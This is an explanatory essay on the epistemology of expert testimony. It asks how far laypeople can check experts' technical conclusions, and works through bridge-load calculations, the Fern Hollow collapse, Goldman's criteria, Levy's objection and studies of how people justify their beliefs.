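# Can laypeople verify expert technical conclusions by tracing their own reasons for believing them?

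## What does it mean to check an expert's conclusion by tracing your own reasons?

People hold many technical beliefs they have never checked, such as that a bridge will bear a lorry, that a vaccine is safe, or that the earth is billions of years old. They believe these things mostly because somebody told them. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long asked when it is reasonable to believe things on that basis. A narrower, more practical question is how much of an expert's conclusion someone without training can check, once they already believe it, by tracing their own reasons. To do this, they write down why they hold the belief, then why they believe each of those reasons, and continue for as long as they can.

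As Lipton (1998) pointed out in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, people depend on others even to know their own birthdays and who their biological parents are. Experts depend on others too, because they are laypeople outside their own fields. A layperson is someone without training in the field to which a claim belongs, so a heart surgeon is a layperson about bridges.

### Claims, reasons and testimony

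A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry". A reason is anything that counts in favour of believing it. Most reasons are also claims, so one can ask for reasons to believe them too. This produces a chain of justification, which consists of the claim, the reasons for it, the reasons for those reasons, and so on. Where such a chain may properly stop is an old problem in philosophy. The chain usually branches, because a claim usually rests on several reasons at once.

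Testimony is anything a person believes because someone said or wrote it. The word covers textbooks, road signs and instrument manuals as well as witnesses in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* opens with a friend who tells you that your team won last night. Your belief is clearly justified if you know her to be a reliable sports reporter, but this is much less clear if a complete stranger tells you the same thing. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what she hears unless she has grounds for doubt. Tracing one's reasons seems useful on either view, since it can show whether one has those positive reasons and can also turn up grounds for doubt.

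A first-order reason, such as a measurement of the steel or a calculation of the load, bears on the claim itself. A second-order reason, such as the engineer's track record, is a reason to think that someone else has good first-order reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued against the philosopher John Hardwig's description of lay reliance on experts as "blind", because a layperson can have second-order reasons without having any of the expert's own reasons.

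Some communities have kept the second-order part of the chain in writing. Professional memorisers passed on hadith, the reports of what the prophet Muhammad said and did, over many generations. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a report's authenticity depended on each link in the chain of people who had told it. Technical beliefs hardly ever come with such a record, and a driver who trusts a bridge could not name anyone in the chain behind that belief.

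### Having reasons, stating them, understanding and verifying

A person who can't say why she believes something may still have good reason to believe it. William Alston, in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, complained that philosophers constantly confuse being justified in a belief, which is a state a person is in, with justifying it, which is something a person does. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if she never defends the belief. Goldman, in an essay on justified belief, likewise left open whether a justified believer can state a justification at all. So a person who tries to trace her reasons and comes up short has learned something about what she can state, but she may still have had good reasons. Someone can also recite fluent reasons that support very little.

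Understanding why a claim is true is different from having good reasons to believe it. A person understands why a bridge holds if she grasps that a load bends a beam, stretching its underside and squeezing its top, and that the steel is strong enough to take both. A bus passenger can have excellent reasons to believe that the bridge will hold without understanding any of this. Even a student who follows the explanation perfectly can be wrong about a particular bridge if it has a crack in it.

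Verifying a claim means doing something whose result would probably have been different if the claim were false. This too can happen without understanding. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in the year 2000 could only guess whether that was true, but on the day itself anyone in the street in Santa Fe can check by looking up, without knowing any astronomy. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" when a layperson cannot judge it and "exoteric" when she can, and the eclipse example shows that an esoteric statement can later become exoteric.

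### The conclusion, the argument and the arguer

A layperson can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by watching for it, without knowing how the astronomer reached it. Such direct checks are the most convincing, but for technical claims they are often too late, too expensive or too dangerous. For example, driving an overweight lorry across a bridge would test whether it can bear the load, but the bridge could collapse under the driver.

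Alternatively, a person can check whether the argument's premises are true and whether they support the conclusion. Goldman calls the result "direct" justification, and he thinks laypeople seldom get it from experts' arguments because so many of the premises are esoteric. An argument can fail this check even when its conclusion is true, as when someone gets the right answer by the wrong method.

A layperson can instead check the expert's training, record and interests. Listening to an argument can also be a way of judging the expert. Suppose one expert has a rebuttal to every point her opponent makes, and the opponent never has one in return. A listener who cannot judge any of the rebuttals may still infer, with some reason, that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this "indirect" justification, and warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can create the same impression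 by polish alone. The listener may well think she has followed the argument when she has actually formed a view of the person making it.

### A 20-metre bridge and a 400 kN lorry

Suppose a highway authority has put up a sign at a bridge with a single 20-metre span. The sign gives the limit as 400 kilonewtons (kN), the weight of a lorry of about 41 tonnes. A driver with no engineering training believes that the bridge can carry such a lorry. If someone asked her why, she might write down the following reasons.

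| Her reason | Observation or testimony? | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries have crossed and the bridge is still standing | Observation, if she watched them | The bridge (first-order) |
| Some of those lorries weighed about 400 kN | Testimony: she has never weighed a lorry | The bridge (first-order) |
| The sign gives 400 kN as the limit | She observes the sign; the number on it is testimony | The people who set the limit (second-order) |
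| Inspectors examine the bridge and would report a fault | Testimony, much of it half-remembered | The people who look after it (second-order) |

Only the first reason rests entirely on observation, and it is weaker than it looks, because it concerns past days and lorries of unknown weight. When she asks why she believes the number on the sign, she answers that engineers worked it out. When she asks why she believes they did so properly, her answer is about employers, licences and universities, so within two steps her reasons are no longer about the steel.

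Now suppose that an engineer shows her a simplified version of the calculation. He treats the bridge as one beam that rests on a support at each end, and the lorry as a single load P in the middle, where it bends the beam most. Each support pushes up with half the load. The bending moment (the turning effect that bends the beam, a force multiplied by a distance) at the middle is that half-load times half the span L:

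M = P/2 × L/2 = PL/4 = (400 kN × 20 m) / 4 = 2,000 kN·m

To get the stress in the steel he divides by the section modulus, a number that expresses how well the shape of the beam's cross-section resists bending. For this beam it is 0.01 cubic metres:

stress = 2,000 kN·m / 0.01 m³ = 200,000 kN/m² = 200 MPa

The steel begins to deform permanently at 355 MPa, its yield strength. Since 200 MPa is well below that, the beam passes.

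The driver can redo the arithmetic on her phone and check the units. With some school physics, she can follow why the formula is PL/4. She can look up 355 MPa in a table of steels, though she would be relying on testimony again. These are real checks, because she would have a good chance of catching a misplaced decimal point.

She can't tell whether the formula applies. PL/4 is right for a beam that rests freely on two supports and carries one load at its midpoint. A real lorry spreads its weight over several axles, and if it spread that weight evenly over the whole span, the moment would be half as large, so the engineer's assumption here is on the safe side. But he has left out the weight of the bridge. Suppose the deck, steel and asphalt together weigh 30 kN per metre, which is plausible for a narrow bridge with a concrete deck. The moment from an evenly spread load w is wL²/8, here 1,500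 kN·m, which adds 150 MPa. The total is now 350 MPa against a limit of 355, which leaves almost no margin even though every line of the original calculation is correct.

Other things are missing too. Repeated loads can cause fatigue, in which cracks grow at stresses far below yield. The squeezed part of a slender beam can buckle (bow out sideways) before the steel reaches its yield strength. A moving lorry bounces, so it presses down harder than its weight, and a second lorry may be right behind it.

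Checking a step is therefore very different from noticing an omission. When the driver checks a step, she has it in front of her, and usually the rule for checking it too. To notice an omission, she needs a list from somewhere else of everything that should be there. Engineers spend much of their training learning that list. Goldman makes the related point that a novice usually doesn't know most of the "defeaters" of an expert's argument, meaning the facts that would undermine it.

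Training may not be enough either. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people diagrams that grouped the reasons a car might not start into categories. When the researchers removed whole categories, people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing, and this held for experienced mechanics as well as for students. The mechanics presumably knew about the missing faults and would have named them if asked, but seeing a tidy diagram apparently kept them from considering what it left out. This is one study of one kind of diagram.

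### When the sign was wrong

Drivers on the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh had all the reasons in the table. The bridge had carried traffic for about half a century. Since 2014 a sign had given its weight limit as 26 tons. Inspectors had examined it every two years from 2005 and every year from 2014. On 28 January 2022 it fell about 100 feet into a park with a bus and four cars on it. The bus weighed about 22 tons, which was within the limit.

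The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated, found three errors in the 2014 calculation behind the sign, and explained them in *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024):

- The analysts assumed 3 inches of asphalt on the deck. There was nearly twice as much, and so more dead weight.
- They used a buckling factor for the legs that was appropriate only with working cross-bracing. The legs had cables instead, which did not hold them well enough.
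- They took the steel that corrosion had eaten away at critical spots and averaged the loss over the whole length of the leg, so that holes in one place became a slight thinning everywhere.

With all three errors corrected, the limit would have been below 3 tons, and the rules would have required the city to close the bridge. None of the three was a mistake in arithmetic, so a driver who redid the calculation from the same inputs would presumably also have gotten 26 tons.

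Corrosion brought down the bridge, which rating errors had kept open. Most of a steel plate near the foot of the southwest leg had rusted to about an eighth of its original thickness. The driver was right to believe that the bridge was being inspected. Inspectors had repeatedly recommended repairs to the legs since 2007, and in 2021 they recorded a hole a foot square in the southwest leg, but the city had not carried out the repairs. The driver's mistake was to assume that someone repairs the damage inspectors report, an assumption few drivers would think to write down when tracing their reasons.

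A second opinion does not always catch an omission, because a whole profession can make the same one. After the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, the NTSB found that the gusset plates, which join the beams of a truss, were too weak as designed. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, the NTSB also criticised officials' generally accepted practice of leaving gusset plates out of load ratings. A second engineer who followed that practice would have left them out too.

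### What people hope to gain by it

One hope is that tracing exposes unsupported beliefs. The Fern Hollow case partly supports this. A driver who wrote out every step of her reasoning, including the step from "inspectors report faults" to "the city repairs them", would have found that she had no particular reason to believe that step. To learn that it was false, she would still have had to ask the city or read the inspection reports. But she would have known to ask whether the city made the repairs, which requires no engineering knowledge.

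The more ambitious hope is that tracing lets people accept a conclusion without deferring to anyone. *Evaluating scientific claims*, a post from Scientific American's former blog network, defends a version of this. It argues that a non-scientist who is good at critical thinking may be unable to judge raw data but can judge how a scientist uses the data: what she expected to observe if her hypothesis was true, what she expected if it was false, and what she then observed. The post concedes that this does little against a scientist who fabricates evidence and arranges it in the right logical order. The bridge calculation suggests that the method can also fail when the expert is honest. The engineer's numbers were right and his logic was in order, but he had left out a load almost as important as the lorry.

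The New Atlantis' *Hard to Believe* puts the burden on experts instead, asking them to show their methods so that laypeople can do more than defer. Its main example is forensic hair analysis. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed 268 trials in which prosecutors had used such evidence and found flawed testimony by FBI scientists in 257 of them. In response, the biologist Eric Lander proposed that no expert should testify without a public database of samples, objective criteria for declaring a match, and peer-reviewed studies that validate the method. A juror could apply that rule and discount a witness who had none of the three, which would have helped a great deal in those trials. But if the witness had all three, the juror would still have to trust the reviewers' judgment that the studies were sound. That is still an appeal to authority, which the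 essay grants is often unavoidable.

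## If the evidence belongs to the expert, what reason does the layperson have?

Within two steps, the driver at the bridge had run out of reasons about steel and had only reasons about engineers. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that such reasons can be enough to make a belief rational. He started from beliefs of his own for which he had no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs but not for all of them, because he had too many and much of the evidence takes years of training to understand.

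### Hardwig's argument

Take a claim p, an expert A who has evidence for it, and a layperson B who has none. Evidence here means anything that counts towards establishing that p is true, including sound arguments as well as facts. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. These are second-order reasons, and they usually come down to grounds for thinking that A has done the inquiry the question needs. The inquiry can be trivial: Hardwig would take a service station attendant's word that his oil was fine, without calling the attendant an expert. When the inquiry was long and systematic, B may lack A's evidence in four ways:

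1. B hasn't done the inquiry.
2. B isn't competent to do it, and may never be. Hardwig had struggled badly with first-year calculus, and he suspected that no amount of effort would get him the evidence for relativity.
3. B can't tell how good the evidence is. Hardwig thought he might understand studies of how the mass media influence voters, but he knew too little about research methods in social science to judge them.
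4. B may not even understand the evidence. Hardwig couldn't read the books and articles that support relativity.

Hardwig holds that B's belief can be rational even if all four are true. In any complex society, far more information is relevant to people's beliefs than any one person could learn. If B needed A's evidence to be rational, most people's beliefs would be irrational, and increasingly so as the society learned more. Hardwig finds that absurd. Calling most beliefs irrational would also mean that the word no longer distinguished a patient who trusts a cardiologist from one who trusts a horoscope.

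B can check on A by asking a third person, C. For example, a patient who is told to see a cardiologist can ask other doctors which of the local ones is good. He then has reasons to believe that C has reasons to believe that A has reasons to believe p. He is still relying on experts, just more of them. However long the chain gets, it must end in somebody who has the evidence, because people can't make a claim true by believing it or vouching for each other. A rumour can pass through a thousand sincere people, none of whom saw anything. B is too far from the source to see whether the chain ends in evidence or in another rumour.

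Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. He calls the opposite view, which he traces to Kant and Descartes, a "romantic ideal". A layperson who overrules an expert replaces a belief based on a long inquiry with one based on a short inquiry. Someone who did this on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Even a layperson who picks the second-best expert does better than she would alone. She may raise objections, but the expert and the expert's colleagues have to judge them, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. If the experts disagree, she should suspend judgement or admit that she is choosing on a nonrational basis.

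He allows one large exception. B can rationally refuse to defer if she has reason to think that A is lying, has a stake in the answer, or is covering for colleagues. Such personal objections matter more when they come from laypeople than from other experts, because experts can test a biased colleague's arguments directly.

This rule is too strong unless applied claim by claim. A driver who asked whether Pittsburgh had repaired the Fern Hollow Bridge, for example, would not have been overruling any engineer.

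### The physicists were laypeople too

Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics article whose 99 authors measured how often a beam of high-energy light produces charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig how the work was done. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charm. One group, which analysed about a third of the data, spent some 60 person-years on the analysis.

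Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and trying would have been pointless because Bugg expected a better technique to overtake the result within three years. Many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own article. All of them were experimentalists, who couldn't have revised the theory if the result had required it. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

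Hardwig reduces this to a small network of people. A knows m, and B knows n. C accepts m on A's word and infers o from it. D accepts n from B and o from C, and infers p from the two together. E accepts p from D. Nobody in the network has all the evidence for p, so it is unclear whether anyone knows p. Hardwig suggests that either D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the group knows p and no member does. He thinks the second answer might be easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something must have the evidence for it.

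The network is discouraging for someone tracing her reasons. Even if D answered all her questions honestly over the phone, she would learn only one inference first-hand and get the names of two more people to ask.

### Is an expert's word evidence?

Hardwig also made the stranger claim that B's reasons for believing p are not evidence for p at all. He says the case for p is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence for it. If another expert has evidence against p, A's evidence counts against that expert's evidence, but B's trust in A does not.

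Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, replies with probabilities. He treats something as evidence for a claim if learning it should raise one's confidence in the claim. Suppose a layperson thinks there is a 30% chance that an astrophysicist has good evidence for some claim about black holes. She thinks the claim is 90% likely if the astrophysicist has that evidence and 40% likely otherwise. Her confidence in the claim should then be

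0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

Now the astrophysicist asserts the claim as an expert, and the layperson raises her 30% to 80%:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

The assertion has raised her confidence from 55% to 80%, so by this definition it is evidence. The theorem behind Moretti's argument has three conditions: the assertion must make it more likely that the expert has good evidence, good evidence must make the claim more likely, and the assertion must not count against the claim once one knows whether the expert has that evidence. These conditions normally hold in the natural sciences. Moretti sets the social sciences aside because a famous economist's prediction that the market will fall can make it fall.

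Much of this dispute is about the word "evidence". Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker. "Many experts say so" is a poor answer if someone asks what the evidence is that smoking causes lung cancer, but a good one if they ask a layperson what *her* evidence is. Similarly, engineers rating a bridge shouldn't add a driver's trust in them to their calculations, since they would be counting their own work twice, but the driver should count it when deciding whether to cross. Hardwig thought most of his paper would still hold if one granted only that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's, and that seems right.

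Hardwig's stronger claim, that testimony is never evidence, also causes trouble inside his own view. The philosopher Ben Almassi pointed this out, and Moretti develops the point. Experts get many of their beliefs from other experts, as the physics article illustrates. If testimony is never evidence, an expert who believes p on a colleague's word has no evidence for p. But B was supposed to trust her because she has evidence. Hardwig could reply that B should trust only experts who did the research themselves. But B usually can't tell whether they did, and sometimes she can tell that they didn't, as when a lecturer teaches an introductory physics course. It would be odd to call the students irrational for believing the lecturer. Dropping the claim that testimony isn't evidence removes the problem, and the chain of testimony must still end in somebody's measurement or proof.

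### Replacing one's own judgement, or adding to it

Linda Zagzebski, Michael Huemer and Thomas Grundmann have each defended pre-emptive deference, in which the expert's view replaces the layperson's own reasons about the question rather than just getting a lot of weight alongside them. On this view, someone who learns what climate scientists think should set aside her own reading of the temperature records instead of averaging it with their view.

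Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* gives the usual argument for laypeople giving their own assessment no weight. A perfect reasoner might give her own assessment exactly the small weight it deserves, but real people are overconfident and will give it too much, so they will probably end up with more true beliefs if they give it none. Jennifer Lackey objects that an expert might say something obviously absurd, and a layperson who had set all her own reasons aside would have no basis for noticing. Worsnip thinks this objection works better against deferring to a single expert than against deferring to a broad consensus, since established science often sounds absurd to outsiders.

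Ward finds a different fault in pre-emption, which matters more for laypeople who aren't sure how good an expert is. Pre-emption relies on the expert being more likely to be right than the layperson. But suppose the expert is right four times in ten on some hard question, and the layperson would be right one time in ten. The expert is four times as reliable but still probably wrong, so the layperson shouldn't simply adopt the expert's belief. She should raise her confidence in it only to about 40%.

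In the English case *R v Dallagher*, a witness who claimed expertise in ear prints told a murder jury that he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left the marks on the victim's window. The judge told the jurors that they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. The Court of Appeal later ordered a retrial, and the prosecution dropped the charges after DNA from the marks turned out not to be Dallagher's. The witness presumably knew more about ear prints than the jurors did, but nobody had shown that what he knew justified his certainty.

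So a layperson needs to establish that somebody is an expert and also have some idea of how reliable that expert is on the question at hand. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, a 2025 article, makes a related point about pre-emption. It distinguishes recognising that someone has expertise from recognising which of her judgements have the authority to replace one's own.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

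Hardwig says little about how B gets her good reasons to believe in A. He calls it an often "excruciating practical problem" and leaves it in a footnote. Goldman takes it up for the case where two experts disagree and a novice has to choose between them. He lists five kinds of evidence that she might have:

- how the experts perform when they argue with each other
- whether other experts agree with them
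- what people who assess experts think of them, including whoever awarded their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

He designed the list to get around the esoteric statements in an expert's argument. A novice can't assess these, either because she doesn't know what the words mean or because she understands them but has no way to check whether the statements are true.

Goldman's analysis shows why counting the experts who agree can mislead, even though agreement looks like the easiest evidence to use. Suppose an engineer says a bridge is safe, and he would say so 80% of the time if it was safe and 20% of the time if it wasn't. A driver who thought the bridge was 50% likely to be safe should multiply her even odds by 80/20, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%. Now a second engineer agrees. To update again, she needs to know how likely that agreement was if the bridge is safe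 and how likely it was if the first engineer made a mistake.

| The second engineer | Agrees if the bridge is safe | Agrees if it is unsafe | New odds | The driver's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Agrees four times in five, whatever the truth | 80% | 80% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Checks the first engineer's work and catches some errors | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
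| Inspects the bridge independently and is equally reliable | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The engineer in the second row looks independent because he sometimes disagrees, but his agreement adds no evidence, since he is just as likely to agree when the first engineer is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The third row shows that experts' agreement can count even if they don't work in isolation, as long as each is more likely to dissent when the other person is wrong than when he is right.

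The side with more experts can therefore be less likely to be right. If ten engineers who all copy one leader call the bridge safe, and two independent ones call it unsafe, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is unsafe. Goldman says he wouldn't side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous, partly because he thinks they depend more on their opinion leaders.

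Lackey has argued that real experts always have some independence because they check each other's work at least a little. That is plausible in general, but experts can lack this independence on the point that matters. For example, engineers generally left gusset plates out of their load ratings.

An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap could come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs. Still, if 95% of a sponsor's reports avoid an unfavourable conclusion, one more such report can't raise a reader's confidence in the drug by much. A bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder to spot, because the people a layperson would ask about it share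 it too.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can check an expert's record without already knowing the right answers, because some esoteric statements later become ones that anyone can check, as with the eclipse. Similarly, a car's owner may have no idea what will fix it before the mechanic starts, but afterwards she can hear that the engine runs. Lucky guesses are unlikely when there are very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. Once a novice has verified a few experts this way, she can extend some confidence to the people they trained and the people they recommend.

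### Anderson's more hopeful version

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that democratic citizens can do most of the work of judging whether to trust scientists with a high school education and a web search. They would look at a scientist's expertise and honesty, at how responsibly she argues, and at whether trustworthy experts have reached a consensus. Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople up through people with a science degree, PhDs from other fields, PhDs in the right field and active researchers to the leaders of the field. To judge honesty, citizens would check for conflicts of interest, plagiarism and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Anderson says they should suspend judgement until there is a consensus, then accept it despite a few dissenters.

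Her example of irresponsible argument involves a man who says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist answers with a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, with the hind limbs shrinking and the nostrils moving to the top of the head. The man repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A listener can notice that he hasn't answered without knowing any biology. But if he had said that two of those fossils were reptiles, the listener would have known only that this was the right sort of answer, not whether it was true, so the test doesn't catch people who reply with something false.

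Judging a consensus also takes more skill than Anderson suggests. She wants citizens to look at surveys and reviews of the research, and to check whether a survey's sample was representative and its questions were fair. Few people learn to do that at school. An official statement from a national academy is far easier to use, provided the reader already trusts the academy.

### Levy's objection

That last condition is the core of Levy's argument in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are good and that people use them. But he denies that they can help someone who has no idea whom to trust, because applying them well takes the expertise they were meant to replace.

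His cases come from disputes that last for years, in which both sides can usually appear credible. Campaigners against climate science had the support of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, so a citizen who uses Anderson's ladder finds somebody near the top on the wrong side. Trained debaters will seem more convincing than real experts who are not also good debaters. If a novice points to the consensus, dissenters reply that it comes from groupthink. To answer them, she would have to know how much scientists in that field should defer to each other. All scientists defer to some extent. A biologist, for example, relies on evolutionary theory without being a specialist in it. The point at which deference becomes excessive varies from field to field, and only people in the field are likely to know where it is.

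The other criteria are also hard for a novice to apply. Dissenters say that grants and prestige corrupt mainstream scientists just as oil money corrupts their critics. Levy doesn't think the pressures are equal, but he thinks a novice would struggle to show that they aren't. People who assess experts are no help unless the novice knows which of them to trust. Track records can be ambiguous even for a mechanic. If the new brake pads work, the customer learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether she needed them. The track record is even harder to judge for the Covid lockdowns, because experts disagree about what happened.

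Levy compares novices' assessments of experts to "epistemic trespassing", in which an expert judges questions outside her own field. Philosophers generally regard such judgements as unreliable. A novice who decides whether glaciologists defer to each other too much is also judging a field that isn't hers, and has less training than the trespassing expert.

Levy says the criteria can extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts different institutions will trust the people they endorse. Viewers of Fox News and readers of the New York Times respond to the same cues, such as a line giving a speaker's job title. If one group ends up with worse beliefs, it is usually because it started from worse sources. Rather than instruct novices, Levy would change their surroundings, for instance by making real experts more visible than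 charlatans.

Worsnip describes the same difficulty as a dilemma about the word "expert". It can mean someone with the status of an expert, who is easy to find but doesn't always deserve trust, or someone who is actually reliable, who deserves trust but is hard to find. Anderson's criteria mostly pick out people with the status.

If Levy is right, tracing one's reasons has a serious limit, because it can't show whose institutions are better. Two people on opposite sides of a dispute can both trace their beliefs honestly and arrive at institutions they trust.

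### Checks that need little prior trust

Levy weakens his case by using disputes that have persisted as his examples. He says that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony, and that disputes tend not to last when the track records are obvious. The disputes that remain are therefore the ones in which the criteria have already failed, and judging the criteria by them overlooks the cases in which they worked. Experts don't dispute most of the technical beliefs a layperson might trace, such as the belief that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and the criteria may work well enough there. This doesn't help with climate change or vaccines, where people would most like help.

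A better reply is that some track records hardly depend on trusting anyone. Suppose a layperson thinks there is only a 1% chance that a stranger can calculate eclipses. Someone with that ability would name the right day 99 times in 100, while a guesser would do so once in 1,000. If the sky goes dark on the day the stranger named, the odds that the stranger has the ability move from 99 to 1 against to 10 to 1 in favour. The layperson needs no view about universities or journals to reach this conclusion. People on both sides of any dispute can see the same eclipse, which gives them the contrast between good and bad trust that Levy thinks the criteria can't provide. Goldman's example of landing a spaceship on the moon works less well, since nearly everybody knows about the landings from testimony.

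Trust may also rest on observation more generally. Goldman tentatively suggests that small children learn to trust speakers by checking what they say. A child hears an adult talk about a furry cat, and can see both the cat and the adult looking at it. If he is right, people don't begin with untested trust. But the child learns only that people are usually right about things in front of them, not that they are right about the climate.

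The comparison with trespassing may also be too harsh. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders with relevant skills and evidence can defend their judgements more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that such outsiders also need a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. This argument helps a statistician reading a medical trial more than it helps a novice.

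An expert's record of successful predictions better supports a claim the more closely those predictions resemble it. A run of correct eclipse predictions is excellent evidence that an astronomer will be right about the next eclipse. It is much weaker evidence for her estimate of the age of the universe, which rests on other methods and which nobody can check by waiting to see what happens.

Safety claims are also hard to check against a track record, because failures are rare. Suppose an engineer has approved 100 bridges and all of them are still standing. If he were careless, and each bridge had a 1% chance of collapsing, all 100 would still be standing with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A careful engineer's bridges would nearly always all be standing. The record therefore favours "careful" over "careless" by less than 3 to 1, while the single eclipse favoured "can calculate" over "guessing"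 by 990 to 1. Drivers mostly have the weaker kind of record, as did those on the Fern Hollow Bridge, which had stood for about fifty years when it collapsed.

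## Can people say why they believe what they believe?

The driver at the bridge could write down four reasons as soon as someone asked her, but real people often find this harder. In experiments, many people who are asked for evidence repeat their belief at greater length, and some confidently give reasons that had no part in how they reached their view. A person may also have had excellent reasons years ago but forgotten them all.

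### What people say when someone asks for evidence

In *Science as Argument*, Kuhn (1993) described interviews she had first published in 1991. She asked 160 people, from ninth-graders to people in their sixties, why prisoners return to crime, why children fail in school and what causes unemployment. Then she asked how they knew, what evidence they would give to convince someone else, and what a person who disagreed might say.

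Kuhn counted evidence as genuine if the speaker kept it separate from the theory and it bore on whether the theory was correct, even if it wasn't convincing. On an average topic, about 40% of people offered genuine evidence, and only about 16% did so consistently.

Many of the others gave what Kuhn called pseudoevidence, a story about how the cause might lead to the outcome. One woman thought that prisoners reoffend because they are looked after in prison. When Kuhn asked for evidence, she said that prisoners feel secure inside and that people reject them when they come out. Her answer makes the theory more plausible, but it only explains the theory in more detail. Evidence would be something like a finding that ex-prisoners with a home and a job to go to reoffend less.

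About 60% of people could name a rival theory. One person who couldn't said that other people would "say the same thing I'd say". Those who couldn't name a rival theory were also less likely to give genuine evidence, which makes sense, since someone who can't imagine being wrong has little reason to look for evidence.

*The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*, Baron's (1992) review of Kuhn's book, reports that people's confidence in their theories was unrelated to the quality of the evidence they gave, which is a bigger problem for tracing than the 40%. Knowing the subject didn't help either, because parole officers and teachers did no better on the topics they worked with every day. Five graduate students in philosophy succeeded on every question, so people may be able to learn the skill, but the group was tiny and may have had the skill before their training.

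Baron also objected that describing a mechanism can sometimes be evidence. If someone claims that electromagnetic fields cause cancer, for example, it matters whether living tissue contains particles that respond to magnets. He also worried that interviewers pushed people into taking a position and then asked how they knew "their" position was right. Someone who knew that she had no idea would have scored badly, though Baron doubted that there were many such people. Still, 40% is probably a slight underestimate of how many had something relevant to say.

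Kuhn's questions were ones on which people form their own theories. Few people have their own theory of electrons. Shtulman, in *Epistemic Similarities Between Students’ Scientific and Supernatural Beliefs*, asked 140 undergraduates at Harvard University and Occidental College about six scientific entities, including electrons, genes and black holes, and twelve supernatural ones, including angels, ghosts and karma. For each one, the students said whether it exists, how confident they were, how many other Americans agree, why they believed it and what might change their minds. Shtulman and an assistant sorted the 1,682 justifications:

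| Kind of justification | Scientific | Supernatural |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to a teacher, a text, one's schooling or a wider set of beliefs | 53% | 41% |
| Evidence | 29% | 13% |
| Intuition, wishes or personal encounters | 17% | 31% |
| No real justification | 1% | 14% |

One student believed in black holes because "I trust my physics teacher Mr. Murray", and another believed in Hell because it is in the Bible. Both answers cite a source, and Shtulman concluded that many students' scientific beliefs resemble their supernatural ones. But if Hardwig is right, there is nothing wrong with believing in black holes on a physics teacher's word, and "Mr. Murray told me" may accurately describe where the belief came from. The difference between Mr. Murray and a bad source would show up in how the student explained why Mr. Murray is worth trusting about black holes. Shtulman didn't ask for that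 explanation, so we can't tell from his results how many students could have given one.

His findings on confidence are harder to defend. When students were completely sure of a belief, they gave higher estimates of how many Americans shared it, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, but they were only slightly more likely to cite evidence for it. For the scientific entities, the gap in citing evidence was 7 percentage points and narrowly missed statistical significance, so there may be a weak link that the study was too small to establish. The students may also have assumed others agreed with them because they were sure themselves. But if they were confident because they thought many people agreed, they were relying on something that most of them didn't mention when asked for reasons, and agreement is weak evidence when people copy their opinions from each other.

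### Reasons that were not the causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the researchers suggested it, nearly all the shoppers denied that position had affected their choice.

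In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named products. Those who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, the share who gave the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students seldom mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

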